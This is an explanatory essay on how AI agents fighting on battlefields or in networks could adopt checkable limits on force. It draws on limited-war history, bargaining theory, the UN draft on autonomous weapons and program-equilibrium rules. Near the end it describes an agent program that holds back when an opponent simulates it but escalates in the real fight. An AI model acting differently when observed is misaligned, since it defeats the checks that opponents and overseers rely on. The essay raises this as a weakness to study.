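# Verifiable limits on the use of force by AI agents

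## Limited war and why promises of restraint are hard to believe

In a limited war, both sides hold back means of force that they could use. They may spare each other's cities, stay inside one region, or leave their most destructive weapons unused. AI agents are software systems that choose and carry out actions for a person, firm or state (their principal). They could come to fight such wars, on a battlefield or inside a computer network. Like governments before them, they would then have little reason to trust an opponent's promise of restraint. One possible remedy is a verifiable limit, which is a stated bound on force that the opponent can check. It covers which targets an agent may attack, where, for how long, how many times and with which weapons.

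Scholars have never agreed on a precise test for limited war. Robert Osgood's encyclopedia article *Limited War* described it as war for ends far short of one state's complete submission to another, in which the belligerents commit much less than their full military resources and finish by bargaining. *Definition of Limited War* (Lawrence, 2024) reproduces an entry from a 1986 dictionary of military terms. In the entry's first sense, at least one contestant must regard the war as leaving its own sovereignty and most vital interests untouched, and also as limited in at least one respect, such as area, resources or number of contestants. An article in the military affairs outlet War on the Rocks argues that Osgood's 1957 definition, which was based on the combatants making less than their utmost effort, doesn't define effort in a usable way. This matters for agents that have to check each other,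 because an opponent can count strikes or watch a boundary but cannot measure how far a rival fell short of its utmost effort.

Enemies can show this sort of restraint without goodwill. In the Korean War, American and Chinese forces fought each other directly, yet each side deliberately avoided actions that threatened to widen the war, and both accepted an inconclusive end. Osgood attributes much of this restraint to fear of a general war that would have been catastrophic for everyone. The limits were largely tacit, like those the economist Thomas Schelling studied. The war was limited for the United States and China but close to total for the two Korean regimes. Older wars often stayed small because the combatants, such as eighteenth-century monarchies, lacked the money and machinery to destroy one another. Those means have existed since 1945, so limits now have to be deliberate.

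### Two agents and a prize worth 100

A small example shows why agents share an interest in restraint and why restraint is hard to sustain. Two equally strong agents contest a prize worth 100. Each chooses limited or unlimited force without seeing the other's choice, and each cares only about its expected winnings minus its own costs. Limited force costs an agent 10 and unlimited force 30. If both choose the same level, each wins half the time. An agent that escalates (uses force beyond the limit) against an opponent that stays limited wins 90% of the time. The table gives the payoff to the agent whose choice is in the left-hand column.

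| | Opponent stays limited | Opponent escalates |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay limited** | 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 | 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0 |
| **Escalate** | 0.9 × 100 − 30 = 60 | 0.5 × 100 − 30 = 20 |

Game theorists use standard letters for these four numbers. T = 60 is the temptation to escalate against a restrained opponent, R = 40 the reward for mutual restraint, P = 20 the punishment when both escalate, and S = 0 the "sucker's" payoff for holding back alone. Because T > R > P > S, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent does better by escalating, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both escalate than if both hold back.

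Suppose agent A announces that it will use only limited force. If agent B believes this, B would earn 60 by escalating and 40 by also using limited force. If B instead expects A to escalate, B would earn 20 by escalating and 0 by using limited force. B escalates either way, and the same reasoning applies to A. The announcement does not change any payoff, so economists call it cheap talk. In a single encounter, it fails to prevent escalation even when both agents sincerely wish they could both keep to limited force.

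The result depends on how much escalation raises the chance of winning. Here it raises the chance by 40 percentage points, which is worth 40, while the extra force lowers the agent's payoff by 20, so escalating gains 20 whatever the opponent does. If an escalating agent won less than 70% of the time against a limited one, escalating would lower its payoff, and the agents would not need to promise restraint.

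Some conflicts have a milder structure, the stag hunt, in which each side would prefer to hold back if it were sure that the other would. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024), a survey of the formal theory, interprets Thomas Hobbes's war of every man against every man in roughly this way. Most people want peace, but they cannot identify the few who will attack regardless. The most nervous of the peaceful therefore strike first, which gives the slightly less nervous a reason to do the same, and under some assumptions everyone ends up attacking. Talk can sometimes help in a stag hunt, because a peaceful agent wants to match a peaceful opponent. It cannot help in the example above, because escalation is worth 60 to a side that is certain the other will hold back.

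Repeated interaction is the usual way to sustain cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma, since an agent that escalates today can expect retaliation later. This works only if the victim can still retaliate. Fearon (1995) points out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that repetition cannot sustain cooperation when the side that trusts wrongly may be permanently eliminated. An agent that could lose its servers or weapons in the first exchange is in that position.

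### Why rational opponents fight at all

Fearon's article is the standard account of why war is a puzzle. Suppose two players can divide $100 by agreement, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, if side A would win with probability p, and war would cost the sides c_A and c_B as fractions of the prize, then both prefer any deal that gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B. Such a deal always exists because war destroys value that the sides could have divided instead. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) applies this idea to AI agents. For agents whose interests partly overlap, it defines conflict as any outcome where some alternative would help one of them without hurting another.

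The same reasoning applies to the size of a war. An even split of the prize would give our two agents 50 each, while a limited fight gives them 40 each and an all-out fight 20 each. In either fight, both agents miss a bargain that would leave them better off, so explaining war requires identifying what stops rational opponents from reaching the better outcome. Fearon found two explanations he thought held up.

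One reason bargaining can fail is that the sides have private information and a motive to misstate it. If each player in the $100 game feels certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. Honest disclosure would resolve the disagreement, but a weak side gains by sounding strong. If A planned to demand less whenever B sounded determined, B would always sound determined, and A would learn nothing. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were confident that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at even if it attacked at once. Japan could not resolve this disagreement by talking, because the Russians had no reason to believe its claims and explaining how it planned to win would have spoiled the plan.

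Hidden strength undermines a limit in the same way it undermines peace. If each of our agents privately believed it had a 75% chance of winning an all-out fight, each would expect 75 − 30 = 45 from mutual escalation, more than the 40 from mutual restraint. At least one of them must be wrong, but neither would see a reason to accept a limit.

The other explanation is a commitment problem, in which both sides can see a deal better than war but at least one would have a reason to break it. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without an effective sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. In his model, the advantage of attacking first is the difference between a side's chance of winning when it attacks and its chance when it is attacked. If that advantage exceeds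 the two sides' combined costs of war, no peaceful division is stable.

Our example fails that condition if we also assume that an agent that strikes an opponent at peace has a 90% chance of winning and that war costs each side 30. The advantage of striking first is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which exceeds the combined costs of 0.6. Each agent would need at least 60 of the 100 to be content not to attack, and no split gives both of them that much. This is one reason why two agents that would both prefer a peaceful split might have to choose between a small fight and a large one.

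Fearon himself doubted that first-strike advantages often cause war on their own. He notes that even in July 1914, leaders who believed strongly in striking first did not conclude that war was inevitable whatever the diplomats agreed, and they had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. He thought such advantages more likely narrow the range of possible agreements, which makes other problems worse. His doubt is reasonable for states but less reassuring for software, because an update might change an agent's capabilities overnight and there may be no comparable years of peace.

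### Power that shifts faster than promises can follow

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that several kinds of commitment failure share one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. Suppose two sides are dividing a stream of benefits worth 1 in each period. They weight the next period by δ, a number below 1, relative to this one, so the whole stream is worth B = 1/(1 − δ). Let M₁(t) and M₂(t) be what each side could secure by fighting at time t.

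Side 1 is weak today and will be stronger tomorrow. To buy off side 2 it can hand over everything available today, worth 1, and promise part of the future. But side 2 will not believe any promise that leaves side 1 with less than M₁(t+1), because by then side 1 could take that much by force. The best believable offer is therefore 1 + δ[B − M₁(t+1)]. If side 2 can get more than this by fighting now, it fights. Rearranging gives Powell's condition:

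δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

The left-hand side measures how far power moves in one period. The right-hand side is the surplus the two sides save by not fighting. For patient opponents, if war destroys a fifth of what they are fighting over, a coming shift of more than 25 percentage points in the chance of victory is enough to make the declining side attack. First-strike advantages work through the same condition, because a side that keeps talking gives its opponent the chance to strike first. If war destroys a fifth of the stakes, the threshold is again 25 points, now measured between a side's chance of victory when it attacks and its chance when it is attacked. In our example, the corresponding gap is 80 points, between an agent's chance of victory when it alone escalates and its chance when it alone keeps to the limit.

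Powell also argued that Fearon's third explanation for war, that some prizes such as a throne cannot be divided, comes down to another promise that one side will want to break. Fearon had left this explanation open, though he found it the least convincing. Powell replied that the sides could always draw lots. A lottery with the same odds as the war is better for both because it avoids the losses of fighting. For our agents, a fair coin toss would be worth 50 each. But the loser of the toss holds nothing, while an all-out fight is still worth 20 to it, and a surprise escalation 60. Powell compares this to arbitration, which saves litigants money only when the loser cannot go to court anyway.

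He also doubted that hidden information was the main cause of war. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, although after a few years the fighters usually know each other's strength and resolve quite well. Britain went to war in 1939 after growing more certain of what Hitler wanted. These are historical readings of formal models, without experiments, so they cannot show how often each mechanism would operate between software agents. The distinction still matters for such agents, because one that disclosed everything about its strength would remove the information problem but not the commitment problem.

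### What it takes to be believed, and what software adds

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use a commanding lead in AI to threaten their survival. They call a commitment credible when the other side believes that its maker will uphold it. A sunk cost, which a state bears whatever it does later, adds little credibility because an aggressive state would accept it too and then do as it pleased. In our example, an agent that burned 5 before the fight would still get 55 from escalating and 35 from holding back. A penalty imposed only for a breach changes the comparison, and here it would have to exceed T − R = 20 to deter escalation. Patell and Guest doubt that damage to reputation could be large enough in their case, since a state with overwhelming power might stop caring what others think. They are more hopeful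 where rivals are unsure that such a lead is possible or that the United States would abuse it, because a modest reassurance may then be enough.

They call another obstacle the type shift problem. Even an honest promise reflects only the intentions of the people now in office, who may be replaced or change their minds, perhaps most of all once great power is within reach.

Software differs from governments here because a software agent's decision rule is a file. Its principal can, in theory, show the file to the opponent, hand over a copy for the opponent to run against imagined attacks, and lock the original so that nobody changes it during the fight. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) treats program code, model weights (the numbers that fix a trained AI system's behaviour), company bylaws and government constitutions as commitment devices. In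 classical open-source game theory, each player can read the other's device in full, so Agent B could study the instructions that produce A's choice instead of taking A's word for them.

Such commitments would be hard to verify in practice. Patell and Guest consider making AI systems reliably refuse certain requests an unsolved technical problem, and they note that anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that produced its refusals. A principal would also have to prove that it had not altered the agent since the inspection and had no second, unlimited agent hidden elsewhere. Even when a party can bind itself, this does not always favour peace. Baliga and Sjöström, following Schelling, describe a country that sends troops into disputed territory and makes withdrawal impossible, which gives it a strong bargaining position unless its rival has done the same. *Multi-Agent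 Risks from Advanced AI* warns that handing decisions to AI agents could increase the speed and scale of conflict.

A binding commitment to restraint can also hurt the agent that makes it. If A proves that it will use limited force whatever happens, B escalates and gets 60, while A gets 0. So the problem is how an agent can commit to limited force in a way that its opponent can check but not exploit, and under what conditions the commitment would break. Researchers have pursued three approaches, and a working arrangement might well need more than one.

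When an AI agent's code can be inspected, its opponent can read the agent's rule for using force instead of relying on a statement of intent. This helps the opponent predict what the agent will do, provided that the opponent reads the rule correctly and the rule actually governs the weapons.

A conditional commitment is a rule that depends on what the other side has committed to, such as staying limited if the opponent's rule does and escalating otherwise. Against this rule, B can no longer get 60 and must choose between 40 and 20. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) credits the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz with the founding result, program equilibrium, which shows that programs able to read each other's code can cooperate fully even in a single encounter. The paper adds that early constructions were brittle because they required the two programs' code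 to match exactly.

In third-party enforcement, an outside person, body or machine checks that the agents keep to the limit, holds a deposit they lose if they breach it, or punishes breaches, so that they no longer gain by escalating. The agents don't need to trust each other, but both must trust the third party, which must be able to detect a breach and enforce the penalty even after one agent has gained an advantage.

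## Choosing a limit on force that can be checked and is worth keeping

Before two agents can bind themselves to a limit, they have to find one that both recognise. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) explains how enemies do this when they cannot negotiate or would not trust an agreement. Each side proposes a limit by what it attacks and what it leaves alone, and tries to work out which limit the other expects it to respect. Schelling called this tacit bargaining and concluded that it needs limits that differ from the alternatives in kind, such as a river or a ban on one class of weapon. A limit that differs only in degree, such as a cap on the size of bombs, is much harder to establish.

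### Limits that enemies find without talking

Schelling tried the idea on small, informal groups. In one puzzle, two commanders with the same map each want as much land as possible but also want to avoid a clash. Each must order troops to a line without consulting the other, and the troops clash if the lines overlap or leave a gap. Fourteen people on each side drew their line along the map's river. The other 15 drew 14 different lines, and only one of the 56 ways to pair them across the two sides produced a match. The map had one river and several roads, so only the river gave both players the same answer, whether or not it divided the land fairly.

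A boundary like this also gives a side that yields a place to stop. Schelling argued that a bargainer who has demanded 60% can drop to 50% and hold there, but one who drops to 49% looks likely to keep conceding. Similarly, troops who retreat to a river can make a stand there. The advancing army benefits too, because it can push the enemy back to the river without seeming to want everything beyond it.

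The same logic applies to weapons such as poison gas. The combatants of the Second World War refrained from using gas, largely without a formal agreement. A rule of "no gas" needs no further definition, whereas a rule allowing some gas would have had to specify how much, where, against whom and after what warning. Some partial rules would have made sense, and many might have favoured neither side. But each side could only guess which rule the other would propose, and a wrong guess might have ruined the chance of any limit.

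The Korean War is Schelling's main case. He described how each side held back in a later book, *Arms and Influence*, which is quoted at length in Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026). The United States did not use nuclear weapons or bomb across the Yalu River, which separates North Korea from China. Its enemies did not attack American bases in Japan or bomb South Korea, even around Pusan, which was vital to the American effort. They also did not attack American ships at sea, except with guns on shore.

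Within these limits, the two sides fought intensely, with a density of fire and manpower that matched campaigns of the world wars. A limit can therefore hold without making the fighting mild, because it restrains the kinds of force that both sides have agreed to leave out and may not reduce the rest.

Geography helped set limits in the Korean War. Water surrounds the peninsula, and a river marks most of its northern border. The fighting settled into a stalemate near the 38th parallel, a line of latitude that is arbitrary but was on everyone's map. Schelling thought the main alternative was the peninsula's narrow "waist". An army could advance to the waist without signalling that it meant to go further, or retreat to it without signalling that it would keep retreating.

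This evidence is thin. The puzzles involved a few dozen people with almost nothing at stake, and the Korean War is a single case. Schelling himself wrote that the Korean War and the non-use of gas were more persuasive about the possibility of limited war than his whole analysis. He claimed only that the analysis shows where to look for a limit, and he did not estimate the chance of finding one.

### What changes when the limit is code

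In tacit bargaining, each side has to express its proposal through its actions, which leaves little room for what Schelling called fine print. Two agents that exchange programs can specify a limit in as much detail as they like. They could agree on 40 strikes, or on a boundary that follows no river, without having to guess each other's intentions. Exchanging code therefore removes the main reason why limits had to be conspicuous.

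Schelling found that people who can talk still settle on round numbers, equal shares and old boundaries. In most bargains each side would rather concede a little than have no deal, and each knows this about the other, so both need some reason to stop at a particular point. He summed up that reason as "If not here, where?" Two agents haggling over 40 strikes or 41 would face the same question. Locking their programs after one exchange would end the haggling, but if their principals can reopen the terms during the fight, a limit that isn't at a natural stopping place is likely to creep upwards.

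A sharp limit is also easier for an opponent to check. Suppose the opponent's sensors miss one strike in ten, at random. If the limit is 40 strikes and an agent makes 44, the sensors will on average detect about 40, and the opponent will see nothing wrong. If the limit is no strikes beyond the river and the agent makes four there, the sensors will miss all four only about once in 10,000 times. This advantage would disappear if the opponent could trust the agent's own record of its strikes, which is a question of technical verification.

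A fine-grained limit has a further weakness when its terms depend on judgement. A rule that protects "civilian vehicles" requires both programs to classify vehicles in the same way. If one classifies a fuel truck as military and the other doesn't, an honest agent will appear to have broken the rule. Limits on latitude, time and the number of launches are much less prone to this problem.

Code makes fine-grained limits workable when both sides can count the same events, either with their own sensors or through a record they both trust. Otherwise, agents should still prefer limits where a single clear observation is enough to show a violation.

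Speed is another reason to settle the terms early. Schelling worried that in a restrained nuclear war each side might have only a brief moment to judge whether the limits were holding, and that twelve hours of confusion over how to make contact could ruin the chance. Agents may have less time than that. He also noted that a standard-form contract helps people buying a house because it leaves them fewer things to argue about. A small set of ready-made limits, published before any dispute begins, could do the same for agents.

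### Limits that governments have listed for autonomous weapons

Governments have already listed several ways of limiting machines' use of force. Between 2024 and 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) worked on rules for lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), meaning weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. The group meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), a running draft dated 18 December, includes measures that states "should" take to keep such weapons under human judgement and control.

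The table lists those measures. The draft does not cover what an enemy could observe, so the entries on observation are inferences from the nature of each measure.

| Measure in the December draft | What an opponent could observe | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the types of target, and attack only military objects | Which objects the system hit | Whether a wrong hit was a breach or an error of recognition, and what else the system would have attacked |
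| Limit the duration | When attacks began and stopped | Whether a silent system is still active |
| Limit the area to a defined perimeter | Where attacks landed and where systems travelled | The perimeter itself, unless the owner announces it |
| Limit the number of engagements | Attacks on the opponent's own side, minus any that it missed | How many attacks remain |
| Allow no significant change to mission parameters without a human | Changed behaviour, at most | Whether a person or the software made the change |
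| Ensure timely deactivation, or build in self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation | A system that stops or destroys itself | Whether a stopped system could restart, and whether the others have the same mechanism |

Limits on area and duration come closest to Schelling's rivers. Both sides can tell where and when an attack happened, and one attack in the wrong place or after the deadline is enough to show a breach. These limits are harder to check inside a computer network, where the area becomes a list of machines and a victim sees only the intrusions its own monitoring catches.

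A limit on the number of engagements has the counting problem described above. The draft also sets no figure for this limit and does not cap how many systems a state may send. Even if an opponent could confirm that each drone was limited to ten strikes, it would still need to know how many drones there were to know the total.

Limits on targets depend on how their owner defines the target. In September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair explained which systems its work covered by distinguishing between a commander who picks out a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation, and one who names a class of targets and lets the system choose among them. An opponent can check an attack against a list of named objects, but a limit to "tanks" is only as good as the software that recognises tanks.

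The rule on mission parameters is nearly impossible to observe from outside, yet the other limits depend on it. If an agent could rewrite its own perimeter, that perimeter would not limit it. An opponent could be confident that the agent follows this rule only by examining the software and its controls.

The December draft does not limit the type of weapon, apart from general bans on systems that cause unnecessary suffering, strike indiscriminately or cannot comply with the law of war. In the Korean War, the ban on nuclear weapons was one of the clearest limits. Two agents could agree on such a limit themselves, for instance to use no explosives, or to disrupt a network without destroying data.

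### Whether the UN text lets anyone check

The December draft gives no state a right to check another's weapons. It encourages states to exchange practices on legal reviews, which examine whether a new weapon would be lawful, but this exchange is voluntary and subject to national security and commercial secrecy. States must also have internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may involve breaches of the law of war. Each state carries out these duties on its own, whatever its enemy does, and they give the enemy no evidence of compliance.

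UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists two later versions, a revised draft of 5 June 2026 and a final report. The experts adopted the report by consensus on 4 September, and The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries agreed. The chair presented it to a preparatory meeting days later. According to the transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he said the report covered a description of the weapons, the law that applies to them, human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and accountability, but he did not mention verification.

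Austria told the same meeting that important paragraphs had been removed and that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, so the December wording is not a reliable guide to the final text. But Türkiye stated for the record its understanding that one paragraph still allows a system to act autonomously within mission parameters that a human authorised beforehand, which suggests that the rule on changing parameters remained in some form. Türkiye also said that nothing in the report should be read as requiring states to share source code or training data. Other states may read the report differently, but an opponent could not rely on it to get access to an agent's code.

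At the review conference in November 2026, countries gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to the Turkish outlet A News. They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, which the UN Secretary-General had wanted finished by the end of 2026. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the result a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had backed negotiations a month earlier. ThePrint had reported in March that Russia and the United States were among the opponents of new binding rules.

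Two opponents who want a checkable limit before then would have to write their own. The UN list is a useful source of options, but it is meant to keep each state within the law of war and gives a state no reason to believe its enemy.

### Whether the losing side would keep the limit

A limit that both sides can check may still fail if one of them stops wanting to keep it. In our example, if each agent will notice escalation at once and respond in kind, restraint is worth 40 at the start and escalation is worth 20, so restraint is the better choice. This assumes each agent has an even chance of winning within the limit.

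Suppose agent A learns during the fight that its chance of winning within the limit has fallen to 10%. Keeping to the limit is now worth 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0. If the two agents are still equally strong outside the limit, escalating is worth 0.5 × 100 − 30 = 20, even if agent B responds immediately. Losses A has already suffered don't change the comparison. If it has already lost the 10, the values become 10 and 30, and it still gains 20 by escalating. The threat of a response in kind deters an agent only while it has at least a 30% chance of winning within the limit, since 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20.

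The Korean War is an example of this pressure. In the extracts that Isegoria reproduces, Schelling judged that China entered the war mainly because American forces were about to conquer all of Korea. He did not find that the Americans had broken the rules in a way that freed China from an obligation to stay out. He also thought that a side might accept a limited defeat, because once the rules are gone the two sides may not find new ones in time. That fear is weaker in our example, where an all-out fight is bad but still better than losing. The limit therefore has to leave the loser with at least 20 or bind it firmly enough that it cannot escalate.

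The agents could leave the loser with 20 by fighting over less of the prize. Suppose they agree that the winner of the limited fight takes 70 and the loser keeps 30. An agent certain of defeat then gets 30 − 10 = 20, so escalating gains it nothing. The agreement doesn't lower either agent's expected payoff before the fight, which is still 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 30 − 10 = 40.

The winner must also hand over the loser's share of 30. It has a reason to do so while the loser can still escalate, but loses that reason if the limited fight destroys the loser's reserves. This is the shift in power that Powell described in his work on commitment. A good limit would therefore put each side's reserves out of bounds, as the sanctuaries in Japan and China were in the Korean War. The loser could then still escalate, so its share must be large enough that it prefers not to.

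Slow detection raises the share of the prize the loser needs. If B answers in time only three times in four, escalation is worth 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 60 = 30, and the loser needs 40 instead of 30. If B answers in time only half the time, escalation is worth 40 and each side needs 50, which leaves none of the prize for the fight to decide. Slow detection also raises the penalty needed to deter a breach. A penalty of just over 20 is enough at the outset, but it would have to exceed 60 to deter a loser that expects no answer at all.

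The alternative is a limit that neither the agent nor its principal can lift. Both sides would accept it in advance, before either knows which will lose. The difficulty comes when a principal sees that it is losing and wants its agent released. The UN draft would not prevent this, because its rule on mission parameters allows significant changes if a human makes them. A stronger rule would let people tighten the limit or switch the agent off during the fight, but never loosen the limit. This would still fit the draft's call for timely deactivation. Whether a government would accept such a rule probably depends on the stakes. It might do so in a fight over a disputed patch of sea, but would be unlikely to in a fight for its own survival.

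### Threats that uphold restraint

A harsher punishment could also keep the loser within the limit. If A lost 50 instead of 30 in an all-out fight, escalating would be worth 0 and A would no longer gain by it. But B would probably suffer too in a longer or more destructive war, so A might doubt that B would carry out the punishment.

*The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev, 2007) builds a model around this doubt. Two sides fight a series of battles over a prize. Before each battle they can divide everything they have left, and then each decides whether to attack without seeing the other's choice. Both sides lose resources in a battle, and with probability p one side collapses, the other takes all that remains, and the war ends. If only one side attacks, only the other side can collapse, so a surprise attack gives an advantage. Peace lasts only if the punishment for a surprise attack outweighs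 that advantage.

In their worked example, p is 0.18 and each side loses 1 unit in a battle. Suppose the prize has already been divided, each side has 7 units left, and both would make peace after one more battle. Peace now is worth 7 to each side. A surprise attacker has an 18% chance of taking the 12 units left after the battle and an 82% chance of keeping its own 6, which is worth 7.08 on average, so it attacks. If each side has 8 units instead, a breach would lead to two battles before the sides settled. Attacking is then worth 7.44, less than the 8 from peace. Peace holds because the punishment is larger, even though the sides have more to fight over.

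In the full example, each side starts with 30 units and the prize is worth 12. If neither side collapses, they fight 12 battles and then make peace with 24 units each. Either would have been better off giving up the prize at the start and keeping its 30. The chance that both survive to make peace is 0.82^12, or about 9%.

In the first five rounds, even a believable threat to fight to the finish would not have kept the peace. From the sixth round on, such a threat would have worked, but neither side believes it because both know they will want to settle at the thirteenth. Leventoğlu and Slantchev count a threat as credible only if the two sides would not agree to abandon it when the time came to carry it out. An agent that could bind itself to carry out the punishment, and prove that it had done so, might therefore end such a war seven battles earlier.

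The result applies to limits on force only by analogy, because in this model a limited war is one that ends in a settlement, and the sides have no heavier weapons to hold back. But a surprise escalation resembles a surprise attack, and a mild response encourages both. This counts against one attractive use of code, a ladder of fallback limits in which a breach leads only to a slightly larger limited fight. If that larger fight were worth 30 to the loser, the limit would have to leave the loser 30 instead of 20. Locking in an extreme punishment is also dangerous, because a false alarm could start a war that neither side wanted. The model is purely theoretical and assumes that each side knows the other's strength exactly.

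The risk of a disaster can deter escalation even when a guaranteed response does not. Powell's 2015 article *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* models conflicts in which using more force improves a state's chance of prevailing but also raises the danger that the conflict runs out of control, so a state may choose to fight with only part of its strength. In our example, suppose that escalation carries a probability q of a disaster that leaves each agent at −100. Escalating is then worth 20 × (1 − q) − 100 × q to the loser, which falls to 0 when q reaches one in six. B wouldn't have to choose to carry out a threat that would leave it worse off, because the escalation itself would create the danger. But a risk large enough to deter would sometimes produce the disaster, and an agent that wrongly thought the risk was small would escalate anyway.

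Fear of a larger war can also prevent a war from starting, and Schelling saw that dependable limits weaken this fear. He suggested that the Soviet Union might refuse to discuss limits because America would be more willing to retaliate with atomic weapons if it expected the exchange to stay small. An agent that already holds a share worth 30 would not start an all-out fight worth 20, but it might start a limited one worth 40. Our two agents lose a total of 20 in a limited fight and 60 in an all-out one, so a dependable limit reduces the total damage unless it makes fights at least three times as common.

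## Writing the limit as a program that depends on the other side's program

Once two agents have agreed on a limit, each has to commit to it without inviting the other to escalate. Each can do this by making its commitment conditional on the other's, but this seems circular. If A will hold back once B has promised to, and B will hold back once A has promised to, neither has promised anything yet. Programs can avoid this problem because one program can read another, or even run it, before deciding what to do.

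### The program game

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) turned this idea into a formal game. Each principal submits a program to choose between limited force and escalation on its behalf, without seeing the other principal's program. Each program then receives the text of the opponent's program and returns one of the two choices, and the principals get the payoffs that those choices produce in the ordinary game. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither principal could do better by changing only its own program.

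The game relies on the mathematician John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that programs can read. Tennenholtz's programs contain no loops, so they always finish. A principal that submits a faulty program suffers a heavy loss.

The simplest programs ignore the opponent and always stay limited or always escalate. Two programs that always escalate form a program equilibrium, because a principal facing one of them gets 20 by escalating and 0 by holding back. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* proves more generally that if a pair of fixed choices is stable in the ordinary game, it stays stable in the program game. Readable code can therefore add better outcomes but can't remove the bad one. Like the other results about program games below, this theorem is about idealised programs, so it shows what is possible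 in principle and doesn't measure how real agents behave.

### Matching the code exactly

Tennenholtz's own solution to the Prisoner's Dilemma is short. As a rule about force, it reads:

```
EXACT-COPY RULE
if the opponent's program is identical to this one:
    stay limited
otherwise:
    escalate
```

When both principals submit this program, each comparison succeeds, both agents stay limited and each principal gets 40. If one submits a program that always escalates instead, the comparison fails, both sides escalate and each gets 20. Any other program would also fail the comparison, so a principal that switches can expect at most 20. Neither gains by switching, so both agents can hold back even if they meet only once. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, traces this method to R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988.

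The rule fails as soon as the two files differ in any way. Suppose B's engineers add a comment to their copy, which doesn't change what the program does. A's program finds a mismatch and escalates, B's does the same, and each side gets 20 instead of 40. Two contractors who wrote the rule in different programming languages would have the same problem. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, compare a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". Each program could carry a list of acceptable opponents, but the principals would then have to decide in advance which programs to accept and update both lists whenever either side changed its software.

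Exact matching can still work if both principals can download the same published file. The file can set a different limit for each side, because Tennenholtz's general construction lets a program check which player it is acting for. For example, one file could allow A 40 strikes and B 10. But the opponents would have to agree on the file beforehand, and many of the enemies Schelling studied could not have done even that.

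### Running the opponent's program

An agent that cares about what the opponent's program does, and not how it is written, could run it. If both agents do this, A's program runs B's, which runs A's, and the process never ends. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solved this by giving each program a small chance, ε, of stopping without running the other.

```
SIMULATION RULE
with probability ε:
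    stay limited
otherwise:
    run the opponent's program against this one
    and do whatever it does
```

Suppose both programs follow this rule with ε = 0.1. A's program has a one-in-ten chance of staying limited at once. Otherwise it runs B's program, which has the same chance of staying limited at once and otherwise runs A's program, and so on. The chain lasts ten runs on average and exceeds 100 runs about once in 38,000 times. The last program in the chain stays limited, and each earlier program copies the choice of the one it ran. Two simulation programs therefore always stay limited with each other, and each side gets 40.

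Against a program that always escalates, the simulation rule holds back one time in ten and escalates otherwise. The escalating side gets 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 20 = 24, and the side using the simulation rule gets 0.9 × 20 = 18. That is 2 points less than it would get from mutual escalation, because it sometimes holds back to stop the endless chain of simulations. For any ε, the escalating side gets 20 + 40ε, which is no more than the 40 from mutual restraint as long as ε is at most 0.5. In standard notation, the bound on ε is (R − P)/(T − P), which is 2/3 for the payoffs in Oesterheld's 2022 note.

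A principal might try a subtler program that escalates at random with probability q. Each time it escalates it gains 20, and each time the opponent escalates it loses 40. The opponent escalates with probability (1 − ε)q, because that is how often its simulation shows the program escalating. The principal therefore expects a payoff of 40 + 20q − 40(1 − ε)q, which never exceeds 40 when ε is at most 0.5.

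The bound on ε is tighter when one side expects to lose. If both sides know at the outset that B has a 40% chance of winning within the limit, restraint is worth 30 to B, and the ε in A's program can be at most 0.25. If that chance is 30%, restraint is worth no more to B than an all-out fight, and no positive ε works.

Oesterheld likens his rule to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Fearon objected to relying on repetition in war because a side that trusts wrongly may not survive to retaliate. In the simulation rule, the earlier rounds take place inside a computer, so neither side loses any servers in them. But the last round is real, and the method fails if a program can tell it from the simulated ones. Such a program could hold back whenever the opponent simulated it, then escalate in the real fight and get 60.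 This is impossible in a program game because a program receives the same input both times, but an agent connected to live sensors and weapons might notice the difference.

### Proving what the opponent's program will do

An agent can also reason about the opponent's program without running it. Barasz and colleagues call their version of this idea FairBot. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a version called DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", which limits how long the program may search for a proof.

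```
PROOF RULE
look through every possible proof of up to k characters
    for one showing that the opponent's program,
    run against this one, stays limited
if there is one:
    stay limited
otherwise:
    escalate
```

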